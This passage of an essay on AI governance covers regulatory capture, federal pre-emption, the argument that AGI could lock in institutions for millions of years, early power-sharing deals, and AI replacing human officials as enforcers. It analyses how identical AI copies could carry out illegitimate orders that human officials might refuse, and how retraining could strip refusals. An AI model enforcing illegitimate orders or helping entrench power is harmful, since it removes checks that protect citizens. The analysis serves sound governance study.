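The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance to keep out new competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, similarly accused Anthropic of spreading fear in order to capture regulators.

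The strength of the charge depends heavily on how a law is written. If complying costs every developer $10 million a year, that is 0.03% of revenue for a company with $35 billion in annual revenue, about what Anthropic had in the year to September 2026, and half of revenue for a start-up with $20 million. But the heaviest duties in the California law apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, for which the same cost would be at most 2%. Amodei pointed to this exemption for smaller developers in his reply to Sacks. A licensing system with no such threshold would be much more open to the charge.

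These laws also differ from most of the constitutional cases because they immediately restrict the companies that ask for them. A developer that supports safety tests must pass them itself. Its support is some evidence of good faith, though weaker evidence if it already does everything the law would require and its rivals do not.

Pre-emption is the part that lasts, because a single federal law removes every state's power to act and only Congress can restore that power. A federal statute is not entrenched the way a constitution is, but most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so 41 can block a repeal. A simple majority of senators could abolish that requirement, as in Elster's Polish example, but senators have been reluctant to do so. A weak national standard adopted in 2027 could therefore last long after most voters wanted a stronger one.

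### How AI could preserve a rule

Every rule discussed so far eventually depends on people who can die, change their minds or lose an election. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove this limit. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially any mental work a person can. They argue that an institution could use it to pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

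The argument begins with the claim that an institution could preserve the meaning of its rules. Old laws lose their meaning because the people who understood them die and later readers disagree about the words. An institution can keep digital information from decaying by storing many copies and using each to correct the others. It could store the text along with AI systems that understand the original goals in detail, and perhaps emulations of human minds. When a new question came up, it could start one of these systems and ask it.

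As an invented example, suppose an institution keeps ten copies of some information in different places. Each copy has a 1% chance of being destroyed in any decade, and the institution replaces lost copies at the end of the decade. The chance of losing all ten in the same decade is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. A million years contains 100,000 decades, so the chance of losing the information in that time is about one in a million billion. This calculation assumes that the losses are independent. The real risk would be far higher if a war or a hidden software flaw could destroy all ten copies at once.

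The institution must then carry out the goals. Officials drift from their instructions, and each generation trains the next. AI systems could do the officials' work without ageing, and the institution could regularly compare them with the stored originals and restart any that had changed. Copies could also check one another's decisions.

The last step is to defend the institution from rivals, since rivals have destroyed many institutions that were in no danger of collapsing from within. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to protect itself. A single power that had become much stronger than all the others might do the same without their agreement.

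The argument rests on large assumptions. Someone must build AGI and know how to make it reliably pursue the goals it is given, which researchers cannot yet guarantee. The institution must also face no serious rival. The paper claims only that such stability would be technically feasible, and leaves open whether anyone will or should attempt it. Its argument is most convincing about preservation, where the technology largely exists, and least certain about defence, which would require either unprecedented global agreement or conquest.

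An arrangement that lasted 200 years would outlast anything in Chile or Hungary, and it would need much weaker versions of the assumptions behind a scenario in which machines replace everyone for millions of years.

### Deals made before anyone knows who will win

Some agreements are worth making early, even if AI may soon make rules this durable, according to researchers at Forethought, an Oxford organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argue that everyone who joins such agreements can expect to gain. Today no company or country can be sure of coming out ahead, so each has a reason to insure itself by agreeing to share power or wealth. The winner will lose that reason once the outcome is known.

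A simple model shows how the opportunity shrinks. Two powers compete for 100 units of resources, and the winner takes everything. Each values an amount at its square root, so the first units matter much more than the last. A power with a 50% chance of winning has an expected value of 0.5 × √100, or 5. A guaranteed 25 units would have the same value, so the power should accept any guaranteed share above 25. In general, a power with probability *p* of winning should accept any guaranteed share above 100*p*².

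| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader should accept | Least its rival should accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | 81 | 1 | 18 |
| 99% | 98 | 0.01 | about 2 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 |

When two rivals have even odds of winning, both are far better off with an equal split than a gamble, but when one has a 99% chance, there is almost nothing to agree on and the other's share would be tiny. This reasoning resembles Elster's proposal to delay when a constitution takes effect so that its drafters cannot tell whom it will help, but here the uncertainty already exists and will eventually end.

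The model leaves out two difficulties. First, only the parties to the deal are sure to gain from it. Two companies or two governments could divide the future between themselves and leave everyone else out, and an early agreement would then be a very effective way to bind people who were not consulted. Second, the winner must be unable to break its promise, so the parties would need an enforcer stronger than the winner. Such an enforcer would depend on the same technology that makes lock-in possible.

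### Enforcement without willing people

Rulers have always needed others to carry out their orders. Myanmar's generals had soldiers to defend their veto over constitutional amendments, but Fidesz had none. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, then agreed to reinstate him after most of the company's employees threatened to leave.

Even when each official is unlikely to refuse an unlawful order, the chance that at least one will refuse grows with the number of officials needed. Suppose an order needs the cooperation of 100 officials, each independently has a 99% chance of obeying, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that all 100 obey is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If 100 copies of one AI system with the same 99% chance of obeying replaced the officials, the order would succeed about 99% of the time, because identical copies with identical instructions tend to make the same choice.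 Real officials influence one another, and one refusal seldom stops a government, but many officials with separate consciences would still be a stronger check than many copies of one AI system.

Employees' check on AI companies could weaken in the same way. In 2023 OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave because the company was worth little without them. thezvi describes Anthropic's core business plan as getting AI to improve AI. A company that succeeded at this would depend less on the people who might object to its decisions.

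AI systems could be made to refuse illegitimate orders, as Anthropic's constitution instructs Claude to do. If every copy refused, they would be a better safeguard than officials, because there are always some officials who comply. But whoever controls the training could remove the refusal before giving the order, so the safeguard works only if no person or company can retrain the systems alone.

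Automatic enforcement would also affect which rules to choose. Many harsh or foolish rules in the past did limited damage because judges read them loosely, officials ignored them, or a later government found a way around them. If AI systems prevented this, a mistake in the text could become permanent unless it was corrected by amendment. Requiring a two-thirds vote to amend is tolerable when an army or a court might eventually stop enforcing a rule, but it would be much riskier with automatic enforcement.

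A neutral system that reliably enforced agreements would also make some good bargains possible. The generals in Fearon and Francois's model hold on to ministries and companies because they can't rely on promises. If the system could enforce a narrow amnesty, a general afraid of prison would have less reason to demand a quarter of parliament as well. A government could guarantee its successors free elections just as reliably. Both sides would need to know who could change the system after the agreement took effect, and that neither could change it alone.
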